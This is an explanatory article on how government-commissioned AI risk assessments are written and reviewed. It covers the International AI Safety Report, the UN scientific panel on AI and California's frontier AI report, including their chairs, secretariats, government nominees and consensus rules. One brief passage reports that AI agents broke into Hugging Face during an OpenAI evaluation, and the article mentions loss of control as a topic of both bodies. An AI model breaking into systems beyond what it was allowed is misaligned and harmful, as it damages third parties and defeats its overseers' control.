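# Who writes and reviews government-commissioned assessments of AI risk

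## What commissioned AI assessments are and who takes part

A commissioned assessment is a report that a government or intergovernmental body orders from experts to summarise the evidence on a question. The experts usually review existing research rather than run new experiments. They judge how strong the evidence is and report what it supports, where specialists disagree and what is still unknown. Governments have ordered such reports on climate change for decades. Since late 2023 they have also ordered them on artificial intelligence, mainly on what the most capable systems can do and what harm could result.

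The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes the climate reports. Two UN agencies founded it in 1988, and 195 governments now belong to it. Volunteer scientists write its reports from published research. Government delegates must then agree on each sentence of the summary for policymakers before the IPCC publishes it, a procedure called line-by-line approval. The AI reports are usually compared to the IPCC's, and the UK government (2024) named the IPCC as an inspiration when it announced the rules for the first AI report. Neither the UK nor the two other commissioners below adopted line-by-line approval.

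### The three cases

The International AI Safety Report is the oldest of these assessments. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, such as the models behind chatbots. In November 2023 the UK hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 30 nations agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. The UK then commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead the work, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). His team published an interim version in May 2024, for a summit in Seoul, and the first full edition in January 2025, for a summit in Paris. Two shorter updates followed that autumn. The second edition, with contributions from more than 100 experts, came out on 3 February 2026, ahead of a summit in India. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an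 interview from launch day, gives its length as 220 pages.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, adopted on 26 August 2025 as resolution 79/325, created a standing body called the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (UN Panel). An open call drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the UN's *FAQ* on the Panel. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Members sit in a personal capacity and, according to the Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN’s AI Modalities Resolution count*, serve three-year terms. At their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. The Panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and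 a short thematic brief on 21 September. The brief was about an incident that summer in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the company Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating the agents.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy was written for a single US state. "Frontier" refers to the most capable AI models of the day. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest models. He asked three scholars to help the state work out an alternative: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their working group published a draft in March 2025 and the final report on 17 June 2025. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which requires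 the largest frontier developers to publish how they manage serious risks.

The two international bodies overlap more than their founding texts suggest. Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report and co-leads the UN Panel. In his foreword to the Report's 2026 edition, he explains that he narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN Panel. The 2025 edition had also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The UN Panel has the broad remit, and its preliminary report covers seven domains, including the economy, human rights and child safety. Both bodies still address loss of control, meaning a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. The Panel chose it for its first brief, and the 2026 Report has a section on it.

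### Why governments go outside, and what they ask for

A government can have its own staff assess AI, as the UK does through its AI Security Institute, whose researchers test new models. But officials in Beijing or Brasília would probably read a British government paper as a statement of the British position. An assessment by experts from many countries has a better chance of serving as common ground in a negotiation. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, writes that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to produce credible ones. He adds that institutions lose their authority when they fail to balance these needs.

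Many states have no institute of their own, and the UN says a main purpose of its Panel is to give every member state the same assessment at the same time, whatever its level of technology. For the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), governments nominate experts to advise Bengio. These experts are also expected to promote the findings at home, according to the job description published with the membership list.

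Governments also face a problem of timing, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call an "evidence dilemma" in the second edition of the International AI Safety Report. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, and one that waits for proof may act too late. Ministers can learn from a periodic summary how strong the evidence is at a given date, though the summary does not remove the dilemma.

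The rules that the UK published in February 2024 require the report to be neutral on policy and make no policy recommendations. It must also say where experts agree, where and why they disagree, and what the limits of the evidence are. The UN uses the phrase "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". In practice, it is hard to separate describing from advising. The 2026 edition devotes one of its three main parts to risk management, and readers can easily draw policy conclusions from its account of which safeguards work poorly. The UN Panel's September brief, as summarised in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. That is a judgment about which institutions should be concerned, though the brief makes no recommendation.

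Newsom wanted California's working group to help with regulation. The group offered policy principles on transparency, outside testing of models, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, and took no position on any particular bill. Its report counts as a commissioned assessment because the group argued from a review of evidence, but the group also gave policy advice, which Bengio's team and the UN Panel are not allowed to do.

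### From commission to publication

The International AI Safety Report has the most fully documented procedure, so it is the best guide to the order of events. After the UK commissioned it, Bengio, who led the report as chair, had the final say on its scope. For the UN Panel, the General Assembly set the scope itself, limiting it to the non-military domain and to the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, although members may choose the subjects of their briefs.

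The chair appoints a writing group to draft the assessment. The group for the 2026 edition had more than 30 people. Planning ran from February to July 2025 and publication followed in February 2026, which left about seven months for writing and review. The chair also selects senior advisers, who are established researchers, to give direction and comments. A secretariat organises the work, including recruitment and deadlines.

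Reviewers comment in two rounds. Specialists in each subject read early drafts. The writers then assemble a consolidated draft and send it to the senior advisers, outside reviewers and the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are named by governments and international organisations. In 2026 the panel had nominees from 29 countries, not including the United States, and from the European Union, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Outside reviewers are companies, civil-society organisations and individuals who are neither authors nor panel members. In 2026 they included 18 companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and about 30 civil-society organisations.

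The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the rules of February 2024, sets out how comments are handled. The nominee panel meets at least twice. The secretariat collates its comments and coordinates the edits, and the chair and secretariat try to bring the nominees to agreement. If they fail, the chair decides. The nominees then see a near-final version, and any who still disagree may have a dissent note printed in a footnote or appendix. Companies and civil-society groups have no right to a dissent note, but the writers and chair consider their comments and use them "where appropriate".

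These rules applied to the interim and 2025 versions, and the UK wanted a review before any later report. The UK government's page on the panel and procedures for the *International AI Safety Report* (2024) lists one update since, in July 2025, which changed only the nominees' names. The 2026 edition's account of the process is consistent with the old rules, but it is much shorter and does not mention dissent notes.

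The UN Panel's process has fewer formal stages. Its members may form working groups and consult outside experts informally, and the UN's description includes no round of government comment. The Panel does not submit its findings to the UN for review or approval. California's group published its draft and invited anyone to comment before finishing the text, which neither international body has done.

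Diplomatic meetings largely determine when the assessments are published. Each version of the International AI Safety Report has appeared shortly before a summit, though the first full edition slipped from the planned last quarter of 2024 to the end of January 2025. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had four months between its first meeting and its preliminary report, because the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN forum that receives its work, was to open in Geneva on 6 July. A full IPCC cycle, by comparison, takes five to eight years. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, its next annual report is due in May 2027, when the Dialogue meets in New York. Even annual reports may be too infrequent, and Bengio's team began issuing updates between editions of the International AI Safety Report on the ground that AI was moving "far too fast for a single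 annual report".

| Role | International AI Safety Report (2026 edition) | UN Panel | California Report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commissioner | UK government, on a mandate from the Bletchley summit | UN General Assembly | Governor of California |
| Chair | Yoshua Bengio, whom the UK commissioned | Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, whom the members elected | Three co-leads, whom the governor chose |
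| Secretariat | Staff of the UK AI Security Institute and of Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded | UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, with staff from two other UN agencies | No separate government secretariat |
| Writers | Writing group, whom the chair appoints | The 40 members, whom the General Assembly appoints from the Secretary-General's list | Scholars working with the co-leads |
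| Senior advisers | Researchers whom the chair appoints | None | None |
| Nominee panel | Experts whom 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN name | None, though member states could put forward candidates for the Panel itself | None |
| Outside reviewers | Companies, civil-society groups and individuals | Experts whom the Panel consults informally | Anyone, on the public draft |
| Final say on the text | Chair | Panel | Working group |

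### Three meanings of "independent"

All three groups describe their work as independent. The word can mean at least three different things, and a group can be independent in one sense but not the others.

An assessment is independent if the government that commissioned it cannot dictate its contents. Governments have power over who takes part, as the table shows, but much less over the text. The International AI Safety Report's writing team had full discretion over its content, although the UK supplies much of the secretariat, owns the copyright, and contributed a minister's foreword. At the UN, the separation is partly ceremonial. In a UN transcript of the July launch, Guterres makes his own call to governments, "do not wait", and then leaves the room to the co-chairs out of respect for the Panel's independence.

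Independence from the companies assessed means that those companies cannot decide what the experts write about them. The UK's page for the 2025 edition claims that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". This cannot be literally true, since the same page thanks industry leaders for valuable input and says that the writers included feedback where needed. The procedure does support the narrower claim that no company could insist on a change. Writers without company ties can still rely on evidence from companies. When Bengio and colleagues discuss real cyberattacks that used AI, they rely partly on security analyses that AI companies published themselves.

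Independence from the writers' own earlier positions is the hardest kind to secure, because people who know a field well have usually taken sides in it. In the Transformer interview, for example, Bengio stepped out of his role as chair and argued, as a researcher, that it is in countries' rational interest to reach an international agreement on AI. The report he chairs carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent his views or those of any other contributor, but he has the final say on its wording. The 2024 rules do not require experts to have no opinions, but they call for a group "across a breadth of views" and an objective account of its disagreements.

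## The chair and secretariat: appointment, powers and settling disagreements

Bengio has the final say over the International AI Safety Report under its principles and procedures, a document of 33 short paragraphs that the UK government published on 1 February 2024. The UN Panel began work without such a document, and its leaders have had to devise procedures while producing reports.

### What the chair decides

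The UK government chose Bengio as chair. On its page about the procedures, it says it "commissioned" him, and none of the procedures' 33 paragraphs covers how a chair is selected, how long they serve or who could replace them. Newsom also picked California's co-leads, but the UN Panel's members elected theirs.

Under paragraph 16 of the UK's rules, the chair has "ultimate responsibility" for a report and oversees it from beginning to end. Paragraph 17 gives him the final say on the report's scope, the membership of the writing group, and the content, including the final wording. He also chairs the meetings at which governments' nominees comment on drafts. An academic journal would normally split these jobs between an author and an editor.

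In a note at the end of the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) defended the decision to cover only general-purpose AI and conceded that the team had left out important issues because of the short schedule. He wrote that the team had deliberately taken no input from private companies, to avoid conflicts of interest. He invited companies and civil-society groups to send evidence for the next edition, and both reviewed that edition.

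In January 2025 Bengio used his position in a different way, by adding a chair's note to the front of the 2025 edition. The writers had finished on 5 December 2024. Before the UK government published the report weeks later, OpenAI shared early test results for a model called o3, which beat every earlier model on several of the hardest tests. Bengio told readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote their risk assessments, but that nobody yet had evidence of o3's effects in the real world. He admitted that he and many other experts had until recently thought one of the results, on a test of abstract reasoning, was out of reach. The 2024 rules don't provide for such a note. It was probably the only practical way to keep the report current before the Paris summit, but it put one person's reading of the newest evidence at the front of a text to which 96 experts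 had contributed.

The chair's power is limited in some ways, since he must choose contributors from a range of backgrounds, their names must be public, and the report must stay neutral on policy. In his forewords to the interim and 2025 reports, Bengio writes that it was important to him that the UK had agreed to give the scientists "complete independence". Both reports state in their opening pages that the independent experts, led by the chair, "collectively had full discretion" over the content. This sounds more collegial than paragraph 17, under which the chair's view prevails if he and the writers disagree. The writers have no dispute procedure, because the one in the rules covers only the nominees.

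These rules may not have governed the 2026 edition, since the UK wrote them for the interim and 2025 versions and does not appear to have revised them. However, the UK government's page about them refers to the coming second publication and presents the 2024 document, including its dissent notes, as current, so the UK seems to have carried the old rules over. If so, Bengio's powers over the 2026 edition rested as much on everyone's consent as on a published rule.

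### When the nominees disagree

Paragraphs 31 to 33 of the rules cover what happens when members of the Expert Advisory Panel, the body of government nominees, object to a draft. The chair and the secretariat seek consensus, the chair decides whatever remains in dispute, and nominees who still disagree with the near-final version may have their views printed. The rules do not define consensus or provide for a vote, and the chair does not have to give reasons.

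A dissent note comes after the chair's decision, so it cannot reopen the argument, but it does put the disagreement on the public record. The prospect of a note may also matter, because a chair who wants to publish without dissent notes has a reason to compromise with a nominee beforehand. Such negotiations would leave no public trace.

The interim report of May 2024 is the only edition known to contain dissent notes. Bengio printed two on a page headed "Differing views", both from Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee on the 32-member panel. Seoighe thought the report's general tone was "excessively negative". He accepted that it described the future of AI as open, but feared that its language could make the outlook for humanity seem bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers would therefore take the report less seriously.

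In his second note, he asked for future editions to assess how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the supply of information, and to include the range of regulation that could reduce the harm. He also wanted them to cover human rights assessments, which organisations carry out before they develop or deploy a system, and called their absence a significant omission. The notes are short third-person paraphrases, each under his name.

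Seoighe objected to emphasis in one note and to scope in the other, both of which the chair decides. Neither note disputes a scientific finding. Seoighe may have been speaking for others as well as himself, since Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025) reports that he described his role as a conduit for AI expertise in Ireland.

The next edition changed in line with Seoighe's first objection. Its opening section has a new passage on the benefits of AI, stating that in most applications it helps people and organisations to be more effective. Bengio does not attribute the change to Seoighe, and the companies and civil-society groups that reviewed that edition may have asked for the same thing. Seoighe's second request had less visible effect. The edition has a chapter on manipulation of public opinion, as in 2024, but no chapter heading mentions education, democracy or human rights.

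The 2025 edition's contents list has no "Differing views" page, and the 2026 edition's account of the process does not mention dissent notes. The search for consensus may have worked better once there was more time, or nominees may not have thought a note was worth the trouble. The rules also allow footnotes, so the missing page does not prove that everyone was satisfied.

Most disagreement appears without names in the body of the reports, rather than in dissent notes that attach a view to a name. The interim report, for example, states that some experts think a slowdown in AI progress is by far the most likely outcome, while others think extremely rapid progress is possible or likely. In both reports, the contributors also acknowledge that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Readers can learn from this that the field is divided, but not how the contributors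 themselves are divided or which side the chair favours.

### The UN Panel's "broad consensus"

The General Assembly created the UN Panel without deciding how it should settle disagreements. Tony Oweke, the former negotiator for developing countries, writes in his Council on Foreign Relations article that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution instead. In the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, a plenary of all member states decides the rules on conflicts of interest, decision-making and the approval of reports. The UN Panel has only a bureau of two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs, who must both write and apply such rules. The developing countries had wanted a limited channel through which governments could give administrative guidance, but richer countries opposed any such channel.

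The UN says the members elected Bengio and Ressa "to facilitate" the Panel, which suggests a lighter role than Bengio has in the International AI Safety Report. No public document gives them a final say over the text.

The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a disclaimer instead of dissent notes. The panel calls the text "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that no member "is expected to endorse every single point". The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning that it was not unanimous.

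Ressa described the process somewhat differently at the launch on 1 July. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, she told reporters that when 40 scientists have to agree, "you build toward the center". She said the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, and that the result was "the minimum we all agree on". The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) also reports that she said the Panel required broad scientific consensus before including a finding.

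These accounts do not quite match, because a report containing only what all 40 members accept would not need the disclaimer. A minister reading a given finding cannot tell whether all 40 members support it or only, say, 25. The short schedule probably contributed, since Ressa said that the members, who had never worked together before, wrote the report in about a month and a half.

A week after the launch, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that this approach conceals scientific disagreements. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is mandated to document disagreements as well as consensus, but they complain that it produced a "smoothed broad consensus" instead. They ask the Panel to publish its threshold for consensus, how it decides when members disagree, how it treats minority positions, and summaries of its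 meetings. They also want it to publish members' competing views, with the basis for each and a stated level of confidence. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, as the article discloses.

The criticism is stronger on procedure than on content. At the launch, Bengio stressed that some researchers think AI capabilities have reached a plateau while others expect rapid growth to continue, and Ressa said that the report identifies macroeconomics and labour markets as areas where the evidence does not yet support confident conclusions. The Panel therefore acknowledges that researchers disagree, but nobody outside it can see whether its own members split, on which findings and by how many.

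The Panel does not appear to have replied to the article. The nearest thing to a defence came a week before the article was published, when Bengio told reporters that truth gets distorted when it mixes with preferences, citing the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summary. This is a good reason to keep governments from editing the text, but it does not explain why scientists' disagreement with a finding should go unrecorded. The UN did respond in September to a separate complaint about the Panel's donors, according to Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*.

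Governments had at least one other design to consider. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that a committee of experts draft each annual report and a separate advisory council review it. The council could add dissenting footnotes and amend the wording, with each amendment needing a two-thirds majority. It would also approve the final version, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. The Oxford group wanted to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy, and its plan would have shown where people disagreed and how they settled it. It would also have allowed a partly political council to overrule the scientists on evidence.

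A nominee who objects to the International AI Safety Report is guaranteed a footnote but cannot block anything. On the UN Panel, a determined member may be able to get a claim softened or dropped without readers ever knowing. I expect consensus to do the most damage to well-supported findings that are unwelcome to a few members, but nobody can check this without records of the Panel's deliberations.

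### Where the secretariats sit

Under the UK's rules the secretariat has no vote and no authority over the text, but it is involved at almost every stage. It handles recruitment for the writing group and advises the chair on whom to choose. It works with governments to form the nominee panel, convenes it, collates its comments and coordinates the resulting edits. It also advises the chair "in all their duties", including how to make the report suitable for a policy audience. Whoever condenses some 30 sets of comments can affect which ones the chair considers first, and advice on suitability for policymakers concerns tone and emphasis, the subject of Seoighe's first objection.

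The secretariat of the International AI Safety Report sits mainly in the UK's AI Security Institute, which was called the AI Safety Institute until early 2025. In the 2025 edition, the UK government lists ten secretariat members, eight at the institute and two at Mila. The institute tests advanced models, and the reports discuss how far anyone can rely on such tests. The interim report has a chapter on methods for assessing AI systems. The institute therefore has an interest in readers concluding that testing matters and needs more support. In the interim report, the secretariat also thanked the institute for comments and feedback, so the institute commented on a report whose organisers it housed.

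There were practical reasons for the choice. The interim report had to be ready within about six months of the Bletchley summit, and few other public bodies had staff who knew the subject. Nothing published so far shows that secretariat staff changed a finding, but this is only mildly reassuring because the nominees' comments and the edits that followed are not public.

Some of the work is done at Mila, the institute Bengio founded. Sören Mindermann, the scientific lead who answers questions about the report's content, also works there. This makes Bengio less dependent on British officials, but some of the people who are supposed to advise him on membership and wording come from his own institute and may find it harder to tell him he is wrong.

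The UN's arrangement caused more argument. According to the UN, Under-Secretary-General Amandeep Gill and his Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinate the Panel's secretariat, with staff from UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for telecoms. Oweke writes in the Council on Foreign Relations article that member states were unwilling to give the job to Gill's office and preferred to draw on an inter-agency group of the UN bodies that work on AI. He explains that UN bodies compete for mandates and shrinking donor funds, and that some lobby governments or interpret rules in their own favour. Including the two other agencies looks like a partial concession to the member states, but the office they wanted to avoid still coordinates the secretariat.

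Accounts also differ, in a small but important way, on what the secretariat may do. Oweke writes that governments wanted it to give only administrative and logistical support and to stay out of working procedures and report content. The UN adds "other substantive support as requested by the Panel" but says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. Oweke negotiated for one side and the UN is describing itself, so neither account is neutral. Tucker and colleagues want a clear firewall between the Panel's scientific work and its secretariat because Gill's office has its own policy mandate.

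The interim and 2025 editions of the International AI Safety Report list Gill as the UN's nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel. He had therefore already commented on drafts of that report when he came to coordinate support for the UN Panel.

### One person in both chairs

Bengio has more power over the International AI Safety Report, where he can overrule anyone on wording, than on the UN Panel, where he is one of two co-chairs among 40 members. The UK government also lists him as a member of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, a separate group that advises the Secretary-General.

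Having Bengio chair the Report and co-chair the Panel has clear advantages. He could narrow the scope of the 2026 Report to complement the Panel, which would have been harder to arrange between two chairs protecting their own projects. The Panel had little time before its first deadline, and he had already led a group of experts through the same literature under summit deadlines. His Turing Award also gives governments a reason to pay attention.

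The drawback is that the two assessments are less independent than they look, because one person helped to shape both. British and French ministers introduced the 2025 Report as a global reference point. The UN Panel's co-chairs describe theirs as a common baseline for governments everywhere, according to Mila. Both are built around the evidence dilemma, and a minister who meets this argument in both may mistake the second for independent confirmation of the first. The argument may still be right, and the Panel's other members accepted it.

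In 2024, before the UN Panel existed, the Carnegie Endowment published a paper arguing for two separate tracks, a UN process that involves member states and an independent scientific body on advanced AI. Governments now have something close to that. A shared chair makes the tracks easier to coordinate, but leaves each less able to catch the other's mistakes. Bengio's note on o3 shows that he, like many of his colleagues, can misjudge what AI will soon be able to do. With different chairs, the two assessments would be less likely to share the same misjudgments.

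Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the Panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems, and he links this to Bengio's concern with existential risk. The link is weak because, by Salvaggio's own account, the definition represents a consensus of 40 experts, and official definitions began to drift in 2019, six years before the General Assembly created the Panel. Bengio also told reporters at the July launch that AI "is not some God-given thing" and that humans develop it under rules and incentives they can change.

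Tucker and colleagues make a more careful version of the complaint. They observe that the preliminary report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matches the research agendas of some of the Panel's most prominent members. They do not question anyone's integrity, but they argue that the Panel has not explained how it ranked its topics, so readers cannot tell whether the ranking reflects the evidence or its members' research interests. The same doubt would apply to any chair with strong views, and it is greater when one person leads both assessments.

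The co-chairs' public role adds to the difficulty. At the launch, Ressa at one point told reporters that she was "speaking not as a panel chair". Bengio said that as a researcher he was agnostic about how soon AI might start to accelerate its own development, and then that his role was to warn that it could happen and "we're not ready". It was hard to tell whether he was giving that warning for the Panel or for himself. Bengio's term on the Panel is three years, but the UK has published no term for his other post.

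## Government nominees: how they are chosen and what they can change

Governments comment on drafts of the International AI Safety Report through its Expert Advisory Panel, which has 33 seats. The 30 countries that the UK invited to the 2023 Bletchley summit each fill one, and the UN, the EU and the OECD fill the other three. In effect, the UK decided which governments could comment on the Report when it chose whom to invite to the summit.

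Under the UK government's rules of February 2024, Bengio, the chair, appoints the writers and senior advisers, but each government chooses its own nominees. The rules set no qualifications or term of office for nominees and don't allow the chair to reject anyone. They call nominees "representatives" but don't specify whether they speak for their governments or serve as individual experts. Members of the UN's Panel, by contrast, serve in a personal capacity.

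The rules also call for a review of the membership after each summit. They originally provided for 32 members, and the only seat added since appears to be the OECD's. Egypt, Pakistan and South Africa were not on the 2023 guest list and still have no seat, and the rules include no way to apply for one.

### What a nominee can do

The panel comments on drafts at its meetings, but it has no vote or veto and cannot delay publication. A nominee who wants a change has to persuade the chair or settle for a dissent note.

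In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe the panel's role more narrowly than the rules do, writing that it "provided technical feedback only" and that neither the Report nor the panel endorses any policy or regulatory approach. The 2025 edition has no such sentence where it introduces the panel. The new wording probably protects the nominees as much as the Report, because it lets an official whose government opposes AI regulation comment on a chapter about risk management without seeming to support regulation.

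The only public nominee comments are from Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee, who complained in 2024 about the interim report's tone and scope. Neither is a technical matter, so either the nominees have since stopped making such comments or Bengio and colleagues use the word "technical" loosely when they describe them.

The publicity for the 2026 edition exaggerated the panel's role. The press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) describes the Report as "backed by" a panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. People who gave only technical feedback have not backed the Report in the usual sense of the word. The Report gains authority from the impression that about 30 governments support it, but its disclaimer states that it does not necessarily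 represent the views of any of them.

The nominees have also become harder to identify. In January 2025 the UK printed each nominee's name and employer next to the country. The 2026 edition lists only the countries and refers readers to a website for the names.

Governments do benefit from taking part, since their nominees are supposed to promote the findings at home. The Australian government's web page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025, since updated) is a typical example. It summarises the findings, names Liming Zhu of the national science agency CSIRO as "Australia's representative", and credits four Australian organisations as reviewers.

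### Who sat on the panel in July 2025

The UK government's list of 4 July 2025 gives a job title for every nominee, so they can be sorted by employer. The list has 31 nominees, as Australia and the Philippines had not yet named anyone.

| Group | Number | Named by | Doubtful cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serving officials | 17 | Canada, EU, France, Israel, Italy, Kenya, New Zealand, Nigeria, OECD, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland, Türkiye, UAE, UK, UN, US | Italy and Nigeria named advisers to ministers. Canada, New Zealand and the UK named chief science advisers. |
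| Leaders and staff of research or advisory bodies | 6 | Germany, Indonesia, Ireland, Netherlands, Rwanda, Spain | Some of these bodies may be partly private. The Dutch nominee is a research fellow, and the Irish one is a deputy head. |
| Academics | 5 | Brazil, Chile, China, India, South Korea | China's nominee works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution. |
| Company staff | 2 | Japan, Mexico | None |
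| Not placed | 1 | Ukraine | He chairs an expert committee on AI development, and his title does not show who employs him. |

South Korea's entry lists Kyoung Mu Lee as adviser to Nigeria's communications minister. That is the Nigerian nominee's job title and must have been copied by mistake. The UK government's 2025 edition lists him at Seoul National University, so he counts here as an academic.

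Three of the 17 officials work for the EU, the OECD and the UN. The other 14 are half of the 28 people whom countries named, but that share depends on how one classifies the doubtful cases. The count falls to nine if one leaves out the ministers' advisers and the chief science advisers, who are often scientists on leave from a research career. It rises to 22 if one instead adds the staff of research and advisory bodies, the Chinese academician and the Ukrainian committee chair to the 14. On any of these counts, a large part of the panel is paid by the governments that chose them or by institutions close to those governments.

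Many of these people would find it awkward to criticise a passage that their minister liked, or to defend one that their minister disliked. The academics have more freedom, but a ministry picked them too, and outsiders cannot tell whether it passed over someone with less convenient views. The panel is therefore not independent of governments in any strong sense, and the rules contain no claim that it is. The Report is protected because the nominees can only comment and cannot insist on a change. A panel made up entirely of officials would threaten the Report's independence much more if it could vote on the wording.

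The nominees' mix of backgrounds affects the quality of their comments. The American nominee was a deputy general counsel, Türkiye's was a director general for EU and foreign relations, and the UAE's was an associate project manager. Other nominees included the head of Germany's national AI research centre and a computer science professor from Madras. A government lawyer is unlikely to catch a mistake in the chapter on biological risks, but she may well know which sentence will cause trouble with her government. She could also pass the draft to specialists in her government, which the rules neither encourage nor forbid.

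Two of the government nominees come from companies. Japan named Hiroaki Kitano, the chief technology officer of Sony Group, and Mexico named the managing director of LobsterTel. Kitano has the right to a dissent note because he holds Japan's seat, while companies that comment as outside reviewers have no such right.

Officials' seats change hands more often than the others. Between January and July 2025, Kenya, the OECD, the UAE and the US each replaced one official with another, while no country replaced an academic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists 32 nominees without their countries. Comparing it with the July 2025 list shows that Zhu and three others had joined by February 2026, and the three must have come from France, Ireland and the Philippines. Seoighe is no longer listed, but Ireland kept its seat, and nothing suggests that he left because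 of his dissent notes.

### The empty American seat

Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce held the American seat on the panel in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. By July, Abby Warren, a lawyer in the same department, had replaced him, so the Trump administration kept the seat for at least some months. The 2026 edition lists no American nominee.

Bengio confirmed on publication day that the US had declined to back the Report, though it had given feedback on earlier drafts. The Commerce Department did not answer a journalist's request for an explanation. It is unclear whether American officials objected to the text or the administration simply did not want its name on another international document. The timing fits the second explanation better. The US had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January, and nine days after the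 Report came out it voted against the UN Panel. But nobody has published the American comments on the drafts, so an objection to the content remains possible.

The word "sign" is odd here because the 2024 rules do not ask anyone to sign anything. An American dissent note would have shown which findings the US disputed and perhaps why. By withdrawing, the US avoided both endorsing the Report and stating its objections. The writers may still have accepted some American suggestions, so the text could contain changes the US asked for even though the US is not on the panel.

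The withdrawal probably had little effect on the Report's evidence. American universities employ many of its contributors, and the largest American AI companies still reviewed the draft. But the Report is now somewhat less useful in diplomacy, because the government with jurisdiction over the most leading AI developers can say that it never agreed to the findings.

### How the UN chose its members

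The UN's process gives governments more influence over who writes the report and less over its content. Governments vote on the list of members, and the members write the report themselves, without governments reviewing the draft.

Governments could nominate candidates for the United Nations' Panel on Artificial Intelligence, and people could also apply themselves. António Guterres reports in the UN's *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight* that three organisations reviewed more than 2,600 candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. About one candidate in 65 was selected. In the same statement, Guterres calls this an "independent review" but does not explain how the reviewers ranked candidates. The three organisations that screened the candidates now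 also supply the Panel's secretariat.

Guterres then had to choose a balanced list from the best candidates. According to the United Nations' *Panel Members*, the list covers all five UN regions and includes people from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. IISD, a think tank that follows UN negotiations, listed the countries represented. At least eight are African, including Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde and Uganda, compared with only three on the Expert Advisory Panel. China and the US have two members each on Guterres's list, and Iran and Russia have one each.

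Guterres announced the names on 4 February 2026 and the General Assembly voted on 12 February, so governments had eight days to consider 40 people. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), an account by the UN's information centre for Western Europe, gives the result as 117 in favour and two against, the US and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not vote.

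The Assembly passed the resolution that created the Panel without a vote in August 2025, and it would normally have made the appointments the same way, but the US asked for a recorded vote. The US representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She told the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate a technology that would determine economic and strategic competition. According to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer, she also said that the US would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and criticised "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had picked the members.

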